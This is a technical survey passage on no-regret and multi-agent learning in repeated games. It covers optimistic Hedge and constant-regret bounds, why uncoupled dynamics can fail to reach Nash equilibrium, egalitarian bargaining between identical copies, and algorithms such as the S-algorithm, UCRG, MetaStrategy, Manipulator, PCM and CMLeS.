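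The analysis of optimistic learning rests on a bound from Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*. For suitable constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the learner's regret satisfies

$$R_T\le\alpha+\beta\sum_{t=1}^T\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|_\infty^2-\gamma\sum_{t=1}^T\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|_1^2$$

The first norm is the largest change in any action's payoff, and the second is the total change in the learner's probabilities. The bound therefore grows when payoffs change, because the forecasts were wrong, and falls when the learner's strategy moves. For Optimistic Hedge, $\alpha=\ln d/\eta$, $\beta=\eta$ and $\gamma=1/(4\eta)$. The bound holds against any sequence of payoffs, so it doesn't assume self-play.

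Self-play, or something close to it, matters when the bounds are added together. Take two players with strategies $x_t$ and $y_t$. The first player's expected payoffs can change only if the second player's strategy changes, and by no more than that change:

$$\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|_\infty\le\|y_t-y_{t-1}\|_1$$

The same is true with the players reversed. The sum of the two regrets is therefore at most

$$2\alpha+(\beta-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|_1^2+\|y_t-y_{t-1}\|_1^2\Big)$$

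Each player's movement raises the other's regret bound but lowers its own. When the two bounds are added, the movement terms sum to at most zero if $\beta\le\gamma$, so they can be dropped. A learning rate of 1/2 meets this condition, and total regret is then at most $4\ln d$ for $d$ actions, or about 4.4 for three, however long the game lasts. With $n$ players, the same argument works if $\beta\le\gamma/(n-1)^2$, which requires a lower learning rate.

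Syrgkanis and colleagues point out that the players may use different algorithms, provided that each satisfies the bound with suitable constants. The result therefore depends on a property the algorithms share, whereas the self-play proof for AWESOME requires identical equilibria and schedules.

The improvement depends on what the players observe. Here $u_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the other players' probabilities, which is more than players usually see. Suppose an opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors mixes evenly in every round. The expected payoffs are always 0, so the forecast is perfect. But the payoffs against the opponent's actual moves jump between −1, 0 and 1, and the last round doesn't help predict the next. Syrgkanis and colleagues left open whether fast rates were possible for players who see only moves. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret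 in general games via higher-order optimism*, note that known lower bounds rule out constant regret without this richer feedback, except in very special cases.

Syrgkanis and colleagues also tested Optimistic Hedge in a simulated auction with four bidders and four items. Each bidder chose one item and bid a whole number from 1 to 20. Bids followed a sawtooth pattern under ordinary Hedge and were steadier under Optimistic Hedge. Regret was also much lower under Optimistic Hedge, but total welfare was about the same.

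### From $T^{1/4}$ to constant regret

A small total regret doesn't guarantee that each player's regret is small, because regret can be negative. The alternating players in Chicken, for instance, each have a regret of −0.5 per round. One player's large negative regret could offset another's large positive regret.

Syrgkanis and colleagues therefore bounded each player separately. Under Optimistic Hedge, a strategy moves by at most $2\eta$ per round, which limits how much the others' payoffs can change. Ignoring the negative term in the bound then gives

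$$R_T\le\frac{\ln d}{\eta}+4\eta^3(n-1)^2T$$

Choosing $\eta=(n-1)^{-1/2}T^{-1/4}$ makes the regret bound $(\ln d+4)\sqrt{n-1}\;T^{1/4}$. For two players with three actions each, the bound is about 161 over a million rounds, compared with about 2,100 for multiplicative weights.

Daskalakis and colleagues reduced the growth of regret to a power of $\log T$. They used the fact that when everyone runs Optimistic Hedge with a low learning rate, payoffs change slowly, the changes also change slowly, and so on through about $\log T$ levels. Their bound is of order $n\log d\,\log^4T$. This is a large theoretical improvement, but if we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, $\log^4T$ is larger than $\sqrt{T}$ until $T$ reaches about 13 trillion.

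*Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) deals directly with negative regret by slowing the learner down when it is doing much better than every fixed action. This makes the learner easier for the other players to predict, though it seems to go against the learner's own interest. Each player's regret is then of order $n\log^2d\,\log T$. A companion paper, *Cautious Optimism* (2025), extends the method to players who use different algorithms from the same family.

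In 2026, two groups independently proved that regret can stop growing altogether, which had been an open question. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a bound of order $n^{21}\log^4d$, and Abbadi and colleagues obtained one of order $n^3\log^2d$. Both algorithms forecast from many past rounds and use more elaborate forecasts when there are more players.

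Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, then showed that the last round is enough. Their algorithm, MORM, is a form of regret matching that multiplies each action's weight by a small correction based on how that action did in the last round. If all players use it, none has a regret above

$$96\sqrt{n}\,(2+\ln d)$$

For two players with three actions, this is about 421 at any horizon. It falls below the multiplicative-weights bound after about 40,000 rounds.

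Optimistic Hedge itself is less reliable. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) established constant regret for a fixed learning rate, but not how the constant depends on the size of the game. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, found that this dependence varies with the number of players. With two players, a suitable learning rate keeps regret below a multiple of $d\log d$. With three, for any fixed learning rate below a certain constant and any large enough $d$, there is a game in which some player's regret is exponentially large in $d$. Unless the learning rate is exponentially small, that player's regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

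In their construction, two players go through a cycle of four rounds while the third watches. The third player's forecasts are always out of step with the cycle. To a first approximation, small oscillations in a player's payoffs raise its regret if they repeat in fewer than six rounds and lower it if they take longer. All three players run the same algorithm with the same learning rate, so being copies doesn't by itself make players predictable to one another. (Daskalakis and colleagues avoid the problem by lowering the learning rate for longer games.)

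Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, repaired Optimistic Hedge by adjusting the learning rate in the spirit of cautious optimism. Their algorithm, CAOH, has regret at most $5120\sqrt{n}\,\ln d$ in self-play. This bound grows at the same rate as MORM's but has a much larger constant. CAOH's advantage is that it can run efficiently in some games with far too many strategies to list, including games played over several moves.

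### What remains when a player deviates

Most of the fast algorithms can still guarantee a $\sqrt{T}$ bound when opponents do not behave as expected. The table leaves out constants, and the last column also leaves out some logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Each player's regret in self-play | Regret against anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | $\sqrt{T\log d}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Optimistic Hedge (Syrgkanis and colleagues) | $\sqrt{n}\,\log d\;T^{1/4}$ | $\sqrt{T}$, with adaptive learning rate |
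| Optimistic Hedge (Daskalakis and colleagues) | $n\log d\,\log^4T$ | $\sqrt{T}$, with adaptive learning rate |
| Cautious optimism | $n\log^2d\,\log T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| ECHO-OFTRL (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar) | $n^{21}\log^4d$ | No stated guarantee |
| HOOD (Abbadi and colleagues) | $n^3\log^2d$ | $\sqrt{T}$, with a switching rule |
| MORM (Soleymani and Piliouras) | $\sqrt{n}\,\log d$ | $\sqrt{T}$, with a safeguard |
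| CAOH (Ha and Luo) | $\sqrt{n}\,\log d$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |

The reserve bound usually comes from monitoring. In Syrgkanis and colleagues' version, the learner sums the squared changes in its payoffs. Whenever the sum passes a limit, the learner doubles the limit, lowers its learning rate if necessary and restarts. MORM's safeguard monitors a quantity that provably stays below a threshold in self-play, and lowers the learning rate only if that quantity crosses the threshold. Copies of MORM therefore play exactly as they would without the safeguard, and they don't have to identify one another first.

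With the safeguard, MORM's regret against arbitrary opponents is at most

$$96\sqrt{n}\,(2+\ln d)+21\sqrt{T(2+\ln d)}$$

For two players with three actions and a million rounds, this bound is about 37,000, or 0.037 per round. The simple bound for multiplicative weights is about 18 times lower. A user who expects mostly unknown opponents might prefer multiplicative weights, although both are upper bounds and actual regret may be much lower.

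Players can also keep the fast rate when one of them deviates. Suppose nine of ten players run Optimistic Hedge with a suitably low learning rate and the tenth never changes its strategy. The tenth player then adds nothing to the changes in the others' payoffs, and the nine still have constant total regret. If the tenth player instead changes its strategy sharply in every round, the resulting changes in the others' payoffs can add up in proportion to $T$. The nine then have only the reserve bound, which is still a stronger guarantee than nine copies of AWESOME would have in the same position.

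### Why simple learning dynamics can miss Nash equilibrium

All the regret-minimising algorithms above are uncoupled, meaning that a player's updates don't depend on the other players' payoff functions. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no uncoupled dynamics of a broad, deterministic kind are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. These dynamics run in continuous time, and how each player changes its strategy depends on the current strategies and its own payoffs.

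Matching Pennies shows the difficulty. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again be the two players' probabilities of heads. When $\beta=1/2$, the first player is indifferent, so every $\alpha$ is a best response. For any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the second player could have payoffs that make $(\alpha,1/2)$ the only equilibrium. Dynamics that always converge to equilibrium would have to stay there after reaching it. Since the first player's movement can't depend on the second player's payoffs, the first player must stand still whenever $\beta=1/2$. Likewise, the second player must stand still whenever $\alpha=1/2$.

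Near the equilibrium, smooth dynamics must therefore look approximately like

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=p\left(\beta-\tfrac12\right),\qquad\frac{d\beta}{dt}=q\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)$$

for some constants $p$ and $q$. If these have opposite signs, play circles the equilibrium, as it does under gradient ascent. If they have the same sign, play typically moves away. Neither player has a term that pulls its own probability back towards 1/2. Smaller effects missing from the approximation could still draw play inwards, so this is only the idea behind the theorem and not a proof of it.

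Having all players use the same algorithm doesn't remove the obstacle, since they can still have different payoffs. WoLF-IGA converges in Matching Pennies, but it isn't uncoupled, because each player must know its equilibrium strategy, which in this game depends on the opponent's payoffs. Conitzer and Sandholm's AWESOME isn't uncoupled either, because the players compute their equilibrium from everyone's payoffs in advance.

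In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who don't know each other's payoffs can reach equilibrium by experimenting at random and remembering some past play. If the stage game has a pure equilibrium, remembering two rounds is enough. Under one rule that works, each player repeats its action if no player changed action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they all stay there. From any other position, they have some chance of reaching one, so eventually they will.

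Such a search can take billions of rounds. If ten players have three actions each and the game has a single pure equilibrium, they must all play it by chance in two consecutive rounds, which takes about 3.5 billion rounds on average. Regret testing, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 2006, extends the idea to randomised equilibria. Each player keeps a mixed strategy for a long stretch, occasionally experiments with other actions, and picks a new strategy at random if one of those actions did noticeably better.

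These searches rely on the other players' cooperation. If an opponent changes its move in every round, a player using the two-round rule can end up randomising forever, even if one of that player's actions is always better than the rest. Multiplicative weights would soon settle on that action, although it can't guarantee a Nash equilibrium in self-play.

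## What counts as a good result between copies

Copies can have low regret or converge to an equilibrium and still get low payoffs, as when they settle on mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A designer who controls both programs can aim for higher payoffs, and how much higher depends on which outcome the designer targets.

### Four benchmarks

The easiest target is any Nash equilibrium of the stage game. A stricter target excludes an equilibrium if another one is better for some player and worse for none. In DiGiovanni and Zell's version of Stag Hunt, two players who hunt the stag together get 5 each, anyone who hunts a rabbit gets 1, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both players hunting rabbits is an equilibrium, but the stricter target excludes it because hunting the stag together is also an equilibrium and gives both players more.

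Other targets allow outcomes that are not equilibria of the stage game. One is an outcome of the repeated game that is Pareto efficient and gives each player at least its security value. Payoffs are averaged over many rounds, so this target includes outcomes that players can reach only by taking turns. The egalitarian bargaining solution also restricts how unequally the players may share the gains.

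The table shows the lowest average payoff that each target allows a player. Chicken has the same payoffs as before: 4 for daring while the other yields, 1 for yielding to a player who dares, 2 each if both yield, and 0 each if both dare.

| Target | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stage-game equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates | 5 | 1 | 1 |
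| Efficient outcome at or above security values | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Egalitarian bargaining solution | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

An efficient outcome can be unfair even if both players get at least their security values. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperates, while the other cooperates in a third of the rounds and defects in the rest. The first averages 1 and the second about 3.67. This is efficient because no other outcome would help one player without hurting the other, but the first player does no better than under mutual defection.

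### The egalitarian bargaining solution

Ehud Kalai introduced the egalitarian bargaining solution in 1977. It measures each player's gain over its security value and makes the smaller gain as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{i}\;\big(V_i(\pi)-SV_i\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a joint plan, under which the players may coordinate their actions from round to round. If several plans are equally good for the player who gains less, the solution is the one that is best for the other player.

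In Chicken, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by always yielding. If the players take turns daring, each averages 2.5, a gain of 1.5 over that guarantee. Any plan that gives one of them more gives the other less, so this is the egalitarian solution.

The egalitarian solution can favour turn-taking even when mutual cooperation is available. In an example from *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019), mutual cooperation gives each player 0.8 and mutual defection gives each 0.3. A lone defector gets 1.8, while the cooperator gets 0.1 if it is the first player and nothing if it is the second. Under the egalitarian solution, the first player is the lone defector in 17 of every 35 rounds and the second player in the other 18, so both average about 0.93. Maximising the players' total payoff would instead make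 the second player the lone defector in every round. The first would then get 0.1, below the security value of 0.3 that each player can guarantee itself.

Tossou and colleagues chose the egalitarian solution as their target partly because its payoffs are unique, so copies that aim for it always agree on what each should earn. Copies that aim for a Nash equilibrium may compute different equilibria. The egalitarian solution is also part of an equilibrium of the repeated game if the players punish anyone who departs from it.

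However, the egalitarian solution depends on how the players measure their payoffs. If the second player's payoffs in Chicken are doubled, its gains look twice as large, so the first player dares in two thirds of the rounds under the solution. In the original units, the players then average 3 and 2 instead of 2.5 each. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains, doesn't depend on the units. But DiGiovanni and Zell point out that new options can make a player worse off under the Nash solution, which never happens under the egalitarian one.

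### How identical copies can take turns

Taking turns requires the players to do different things in the same round, which is difficult for identical programs. Suppose first that two copies of a stationary strategy play Chicken, each daring with probability $p$ independently of the other. Each then averages

$$4p(1-p)+p(1-p)+2(1-p)^2=2+p-3p^2$$

In the equilibrium where both copies randomise, each dares with probability $p = 2/3$. They average only 4/3 each because both dare in four ninths of the rounds. The best shared value of $p$ is 1/6, which gives each about 2.08, still well below the 2.5 each would average by taking turns. This isn't an equilibrium either, since each player would do better by always daring against an opponent who dares so rarely.

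Unless something distinguishes them, deterministic copies always choose the same action, as in Nachbar's version of the game. They get the same information each round, so they can never start taking turns. Their highest possible average payoff is 2, which they get by always yielding.

Role labels solve the problem. If the program receives its role as input, it can dare in odd rounds as player 1 and in even rounds as player 2.

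Copies can also use random draws to break the tie. Suppose each copy dares with probability 1/2 until the two choose different actions, and from then on repeats the other's last move. They then take turns daring. On average, the copies choose the same action in one round before this starts. Each averages 1 in such a round instead of 2.5, so each loses about 1.5 in total, however long the game lasts. The draws must be independent, because two copies whose random number generators start from the same seed would always make the same choices.

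### The S-algorithm

Some algorithms reach efficient outcomes with very little information. One is the S-algorithm, a form of satisficing, which means looking for a good enough result instead of the best one. Karandikar and colleagues first proposed it for a few small games. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse a version for any number of players and actions. It uses only the learner's own actions and payoffs, and needs no information about other players, including whether they exist.

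The learner has an aspiration level $\alpha_t$, which is the payoff it currently hopes for. If its last payoff was at least this high, it repeats its last action. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. After receiving a payoff $r_t$, it updates its aspiration:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\lambda\alpha_t+(1-\lambda)r_t$$

With $\lambda$ close to 1, the aspiration changes slowly.

Suppose two copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma with aspirations that start above 3. At first, no outcome satisfies both, so they keep trying different actions and their aspirations fall. Once both aspirations are between 1 and 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both. After a round of mutual defection, they take eight rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation, and then they stay there. With $\lambda=0.99$, an aspiration takes at least 110 rounds to fall from 3 to below 1, so the copies will almost certainly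 start cooperating before then. If their aspirations had started below 1, they could have settled for mutual defection.

Crandall and Goodrich show that every two-player game has a range of aspirations from which copies are likely to reach a nearly efficient outcome. Slower learning can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired. But copies that start with high aspirations don't always reach this range. In one of their games, the efficient outcome gives one player 100 and the other 75, and the first player can guarantee itself 88. If both aspirations start at 100, the first player's aspiration falls far enough for it to settle on its safe action before the second's falls to 75. SALT, a variant that occasionally resets its aspirations, reached the efficient outcome in this game but generally learns more slowly.

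Crandall and Goodrich call a result efficient if no single outcome is better for both players, even if averaging over several outcomes would give both more. The S-algorithm settles on one action or keeps searching, so it cannot learn to take turns. In the Chicken game above, copies with high initial aspirations would probably end up both yielding in every round and getting 2 each. This counts as efficient, although taking turns would give them 2.5. In Shapley's game, a variation on Rock-Paper-Scissors, players could average 50 by taking turns to win, but the copies never settled and averaged about 33.

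### Learning the egalitarian solution from unknown payoffs

The UCRG algorithm learns to take turns. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues designed it for two players who don't know the payoffs in advance (*A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2020). Each combination of actions gives each player a random reward between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution. After every round, both players see both actions and both rewards.

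The algorithm estimates the average reward of every combination of actions, with a margin of error that shrinks as it collects more data. It then assumes that every reward is at the top of its margin and computes the egalitarian solution of this optimistic game. If a combination is worse than assumed, playing it corrects the estimate.

The solution never needs more than two combinations of actions, so the algorithm can check every pair. The copies then play the chosen pair in the right proportions by picking, in each round, whichever combination they have played too rarely so far. Both work from the same public record, so they can coordinate without sending messages. In a symmetric game such as Chicken, they must also agree on which of them is player 1. The algorithm recomputes its plan whenever the number of times it has played some combination doubles. It sometimes tries a combination only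 because its estimate for that combination is too uncertain.

Tossou and colleagues measure each player's regret against what the egalitarian solution would have given that player, and use the larger regret. In self-play, their algorithm's regret grows roughly like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds with high probability, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in all games.

Learning is slow because a tiny change in payoffs can greatly change the egalitarian solution. Suppose every combination gives the first player 0.5, and one of them gives the second player 1. The first player cannot gain anything, so the solution gives the second player the maximum of 1. Now suppose another combination gives both players 0.51. The first player can gain 0.01 there, so the solution switches to that combination and the second player's payoff falls from 1 to 0.51 (provided the second player could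 not secure more than 0.5 alone).

To detect a difference of 0.01, the players must try each combination on the order of 10,000 times. If no such combination exists, the second player can lose about half a point in each trial. If one does exist and the players ignore it, the first player loses 0.01 per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds. One of the players therefore risks a loss of order $T^{2/3}$ whether or not they run these trials.

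The proven bound on regret is also weak for games of realistic length. For a game with two actions per player and rewards of at most 1, its largest term is about 0.46 per round after a million rounds and about 0.05 after a billion. These figures are upper limits, and actual regret may be much lower. In the 2020 experiments, UCRG did better than a simpler method that explores for a fixed period and then commits to a plan.

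The algorithm also has to be told whether it is facing a copy. It assumes that a copy will follow the plan, whereas a later algorithm, Foolproof Cooperative Learning, punishes players who don't.

### Guarantees for a finite number of rounds

In 2021, DiGiovanni and Zell described finite-time guarantees for self-play as "almost nonexistent" and named UCRG as one of two exceptions. Whether this still holds depends on the benchmark. Bounds on external regret in self-play have become much stronger since then, but DiGiovanni and Zell consider that benchmark too weak for copies, because a designer can make copies cooperate. Permanent mutual defection can satisfy both that benchmark and Liu and colleagues' RP-Regret.

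*Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023) studies fairness in a related setting, where agents must divide a set of options among themselves without knowing how much reward each option gives. Its algorithm learns the division that is best for the worst-off agent, and its regret grows about as fast as $\log T$. This is much slower than UCRG's rate, but the result applies to an assignment problem, not to repeated games in general.

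### What copies earned in experiments

Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown tested how copies perform in practice in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2008, posted online in 2014). They paired each of 11 algorithms with every algorithm, including itself, in 600 two-player games with two to ten actions per player, for a total of 72,600 matches of 100,000 rounds each. The results cover only the last 10,000 rounds, so they leave out most of what the algorithms lost while learning.

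Seven of the 11 algorithms, including AWESOME, fictitious play and three forms of gradient ascent, earned less on average against copies of themselves than against other opponents. Two versions of minimax-Q, which tries to maximise its worst-case payoff, showed no significant difference. The exception was Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and treats the opponent as part of the environment. It did better in self-play than against others, and earned more against its copies than any other algorithm did against its own.

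Copies of AWESOME nearly always converged to an equilibrium, so a failure to converge doesn't explain their low payoffs. The program used the first equilibrium its solver found, even if another would have been better for both players. But across the games as a whole, every algorithm tended to get higher payoffs when it played closer to an equilibrium, although the relationship was reversed in a few types of game.

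Other copies failed because they couldn't break ties. In dispersion games, which reward players for choosing different actions, copies of fictitious play often cycled through the actions together and earned nothing. Zawadzki and colleagues suggest that adding some randomness would have broken the cycle.

Lower earnings in self-play don't always mean that an algorithm plays badly with its copies. One of the seven, called Determined, always plays its part of the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff. In Chicken, it would dare in every round, which works well against an opponent that learns to yield but leaves two copies with nothing. Its average against other algorithms is high partly because they adapt to it.

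Q-learning's success also depended on the choice of games. In Crandall and Goodrich's version of Stag Hunt, copies of Q-learning usually ended up with 50 each, while copies of the S-algorithm got 100. Zawadzki and colleagues took most parameter settings from earlier papers without tuning them, which may have favoured Q-learning because it has few parameters that could be set badly.

In *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues compared copies with people over much shorter games. They tested S++, an algorithm that chooses among ready-made strategies and uses an aspiration level to narrow the choice. The 58 participants, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, each played four games of 50 to 57 rounds. They didn't know whether they were playing a person or a program, and they earned $5 to $15 depending on their results.

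Pairs of S++ copies earned more overall than pairs of people. The copies' payoffs rose during each game as they learned to cooperate, while the human pairs' payoffs did not rise consistently. S++ did about as well against people as people did against each other.

The advantage was smaller in Chicken. In this version, mutual yielding gave each copy 0.84, which was better than taking turns, so the copies didn't need to break the tie. Even so, each began by trying to bully the other into yielding, and some pairs had still not settled on mutual yielding after 50 rounds.

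## Separate promises for copies, known types of opponent and strangers

An agent that does well with its copies will probably also meet other players, and may have to work out from their moves which kind it is facing. In 2004, Powers and Shoham proposed separate performance guarantees for play against copies, against a chosen class of opponents and against everyone else. Several algorithms provably meet all three guarantees, but only after a trial period in which their payoffs may be very low.

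### The three-part criterion

The criterion covers two-player games in which both players know all the payoffs and see each other's actions. Let $\bar u_T$ be the learner's average payoff after $T$ rounds, $k$ the number of outcomes of the stage game, and $b$ the largest difference between its payoffs. For every $\varepsilon>0$ and $\delta>0$, there must be a threshold $T_0$, polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $k$ and $b$, such that for every $T>T_0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

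$$\bar u_T\;\ge\;\begin{cases}V_{\text{BR}}-\varepsilon & \text{against any opponent in the target class}\\ V_{\text{self}}-\varepsilon & \text{against a copy}\\ V_{\text{sec}}-\varepsilon & \text{against anyone}\end{cases}$$

These requirements are called targeted optimality, compatibility and safety, respectively. $V_{\text{BR}}$ is the average payoff of a best response to the actual opponent, and $V_{\text{sec}}$ is the security value. $V_{\text{self}}$ is the player's lowest payoff among the stage-game equilibria that no other equilibrium dominates. The designer chooses the target class.

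Adding the algorithm to its own target class would require it to play a best response to its copies, but Powers and Shoham point out that this can be a very weak requirement. In Stag Hunt, a program that always hunts rabbits is a best response to its own copy, but both get 1 when they could have had 5. The designer can ask for no more than a best response to a stranger, whose strategy the designer doesn't control, but can also ask for a good equilibrium between copies, because the designer chooses both strategies.

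In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, however, $V_{\text{self}}$ is no higher than the security value, so the criterion guarantees no more against a copy than against a hostile stranger.

### Commit, test and fall back

Powers and Shoham's first algorithm, MetaStrategy, has stationary players as its target class. It opens with a commitment strategy, the stationary strategy that would earn the most if the opponent learned to play a best response to it. In Chicken this means always daring, because the opponent's best response is to yield.

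After a fixed opening period, MetaStrategy checks its recent payoffs. In every round in which they are lower than the commitment strategy should earn, it gives up on that strategy with a small probability and switches to a best response to the opponent's past play. At the end of the trial, it chooses among three strategies for the rest of the game:

- If the opponent's action frequencies at the start and end of the trial are nearly the same, it treats the opponent as stationary and plays a best response to the whole record.
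- If the opponent has changed but the commitment strategy is paying well, it keeps that strategy.
- Otherwise, it plays a best response to the opponent's most recent moves, updated every round.

Whenever its average payoff falls too far below the security value, it plays the security strategy for a while.

Two copies in Chicken both open by daring and get nothing. Suppose copy A gives up first and starts yielding. Copy B's recent average soon rises to 4, so B does not give up. By the end of the trial, B has always dared, so A treats it as stationary and keeps yielding. B has seen A switch from daring to yielding, so it keeps its profitable commitment to daring. They end up with 1 and 4 per round, which satisfies compatibility.

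The threshold $T_0$ is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{b}{\varepsilon}\right)^3\frac1\delta$$

In Chicken, with $b=4$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 1.28 million rounds times a constant that Powers and Shoham don't state. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes it eight times as long.

Powers and Shoham also ran a tournament on games from GAMUT, a program that generates many standard types of game. Each of eleven algorithms played every algorithm, including itself, for 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted. MetaStrategy earned more than any other algorithm against every opponent except itself. A player that never abandoned the commitment strategy earned more against MetaStrategy than another copy of MetaStrategy did, because MetaStrategy yields to such a player in games like Chicken.

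In self-play, MetaStrategy came a close second to Hyper-Q, a variant of Q-learning that sometimes found outcomes with a high total payoff that MetaStrategy doesn't consider. The players that never abandoned their commitment finished near the bottom. MetaStrategy also scored somewhat lower because it breaks ties between equally good actions in the opponent's favour.

### Opponents with a short memory

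MetaStrategy does badly against tit-for-tat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MetaStrategy's commitment strategy is to defect, so tit-for-tat defects from the second round onwards and looks stationary. MetaStrategy therefore keeps defecting and gets an average payoff of 1, instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating. This doesn't violate any of its guarantees, because tit-for-tat is outside the target class and 1 is the security value.

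In 2005, Powers and Shoham enlarged the target class to opponents whose action probabilities depend only on the last $k$ rounds. Their algorithm for this class, Manipulator, keeps the structure of MetaStrategy but starts by playing its part of a joint plan that gives the opponent more than its security value. If the opponent departs from the plan, Manipulator holds the opponent's payoff to that value until the opponent returns to the plan.

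The deal favours the player who proposes it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Manipulator's most profitable plan comes close to the efficient but unfair outcome described earlier, in which the opponent always cooperates and averages slightly more than 1. An opponent that defects once gains at most 1 in that round, then gets 0 for cooperating while Manipulator punishes it, so defecting doesn't profit it on average. If two copies meet and one gives up first, they can end up with these unequal payoffs.

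If the opponent doesn't accept the deal, Manipulator estimates what it does after each possible recent history and works out a best response. The time this takes depends on

$$\frac{|A|^k}{\lambda}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\lambda$ is the smallest probability the opponent gives any action. (If the opponent reacts only to the learner's moves, $\lambda$ counts as 1.) With two actions and a memory of ten rounds, $|A|^k$ is 1,024. An opponent might behave well after only one of these histories, so the learner has to try them all. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) proves that the cost of learning must grow exponentially with the opponent's memory, even if the learner knows how long that memory is.

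The dependence on $\lambda$ comes from opponents that rarely forgive. Suppose an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects after the learner defects, and then has a 0.001 probability of returning to cooperation after each round in which the learner cooperates. The learner has to cooperate for about 1,000 rounds, getting nothing, before it can tell this opponent from one that always defects.

Many reactive players have a longer memory than any fixed $k$, but some are still close to the target class. Liu and colleagues show that if players forget gradually, bounded-memory strategies can approximate theirs with a small error.

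In a similar GAMUT tournament, Manipulator did best in nearly every type of game and had the highest payoff in self-play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simpler algorithm that only proposes deals and punishes refusals did better than Manipulator because it waited longer for its opponents to give in. Manipulator was weaker in purely competitive games such as Matching Pennies, where there is no deal to offer.

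### Copies and strangers in the same game

In 2007, Powers and colleagues extended the criterion to games with any number of players. They divide the players into copies, members of the target class and unconstrained players, who may conspire against the rest. After a trial period, the copies must do well enough that they could not have enforced a result better for every copy by more than $\varepsilon$, whatever the unconstrained players did.

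In two-player games, this gives a stronger version of compatibility. The copies' payoffs must be efficient among all outcomes of the repeated game, so mutual defection is no longer good enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each copy of the algorithm PCM ("Partition, Coordinate, and Monitor") begins with a signal, playing one action for a fixed number of rounds and then another for the same number. A stationary player is unlikely to do this by chance. One that mixed evenly between two actions would play one ten times and then the other ten times only about once in 500,000 attempts.

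The copies then work out how the stationary players behave and treat those players as part of the game. They provisionally count everyone else as a partner and, among the plans that give each partner at least its security value, agree on the one with the highest total payoff. If someone's payoff falls short of the plan, the copies look for the player responsible, exclude it and make a new plan. A copy left without partners plays its security strategy.

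PCM did better than the other algorithms in self-play, and its lead grew with the number of players. With two players it averaged 0.496, compared with 0.400 for the runner-up, a form of Q-learning. With four players the figures were 0.559 and 0.340. PCM did worst when a single copy faced two players running another algorithm, because it had no other copy to cooperate with.

### How copies of CMLeS recognise each other

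*Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) combined AWESOME's method of converging in self-play with a better way to learn about opponents that have a short memory. Its algorithm, CMLeS, needs only an upper limit $K_{\max}$ on the length of that memory.

Like AWESOME, each copy of CMLeS starts by playing its part of a stage-game equilibrium and checks whether the other agents seem to be doing the same. If they don't, the copies test whether all the agents are running CMLeS. In the first test, every copy plays a prearranged action $K_{\max}+1$ times. In the second, it plays that action $K_{\max}$ times and then a different one. All later tests repeat the first.

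This works because a player that remembers at most $K_{\max}$ rounds sees the same history just before the last move of each test. If it doesn't randomise, it must make the same move both times, so it fails one test. If it randomises, it may pass both by luck. For instance, a player that plays the prearranged action 90 per cent of the time after this history makes the right last move in both tests with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But it has at least a 10 per cent chance of failing each later test, so a long enough series of tests will expose it.

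After a successful test, the copies return to playing an equilibrium. The later version, in *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2013), has each copy of CMLeS draw a new equilibrium at random. Chakraborty and Stone prove that the copies eventually converge, so they don't need to agree on an equilibrium in advance. But this doesn't help them cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they earn only 1 each. DiGiovanni and Zell note that the same random search would not work for equilibria of the repeated game, because there are infinitely many.

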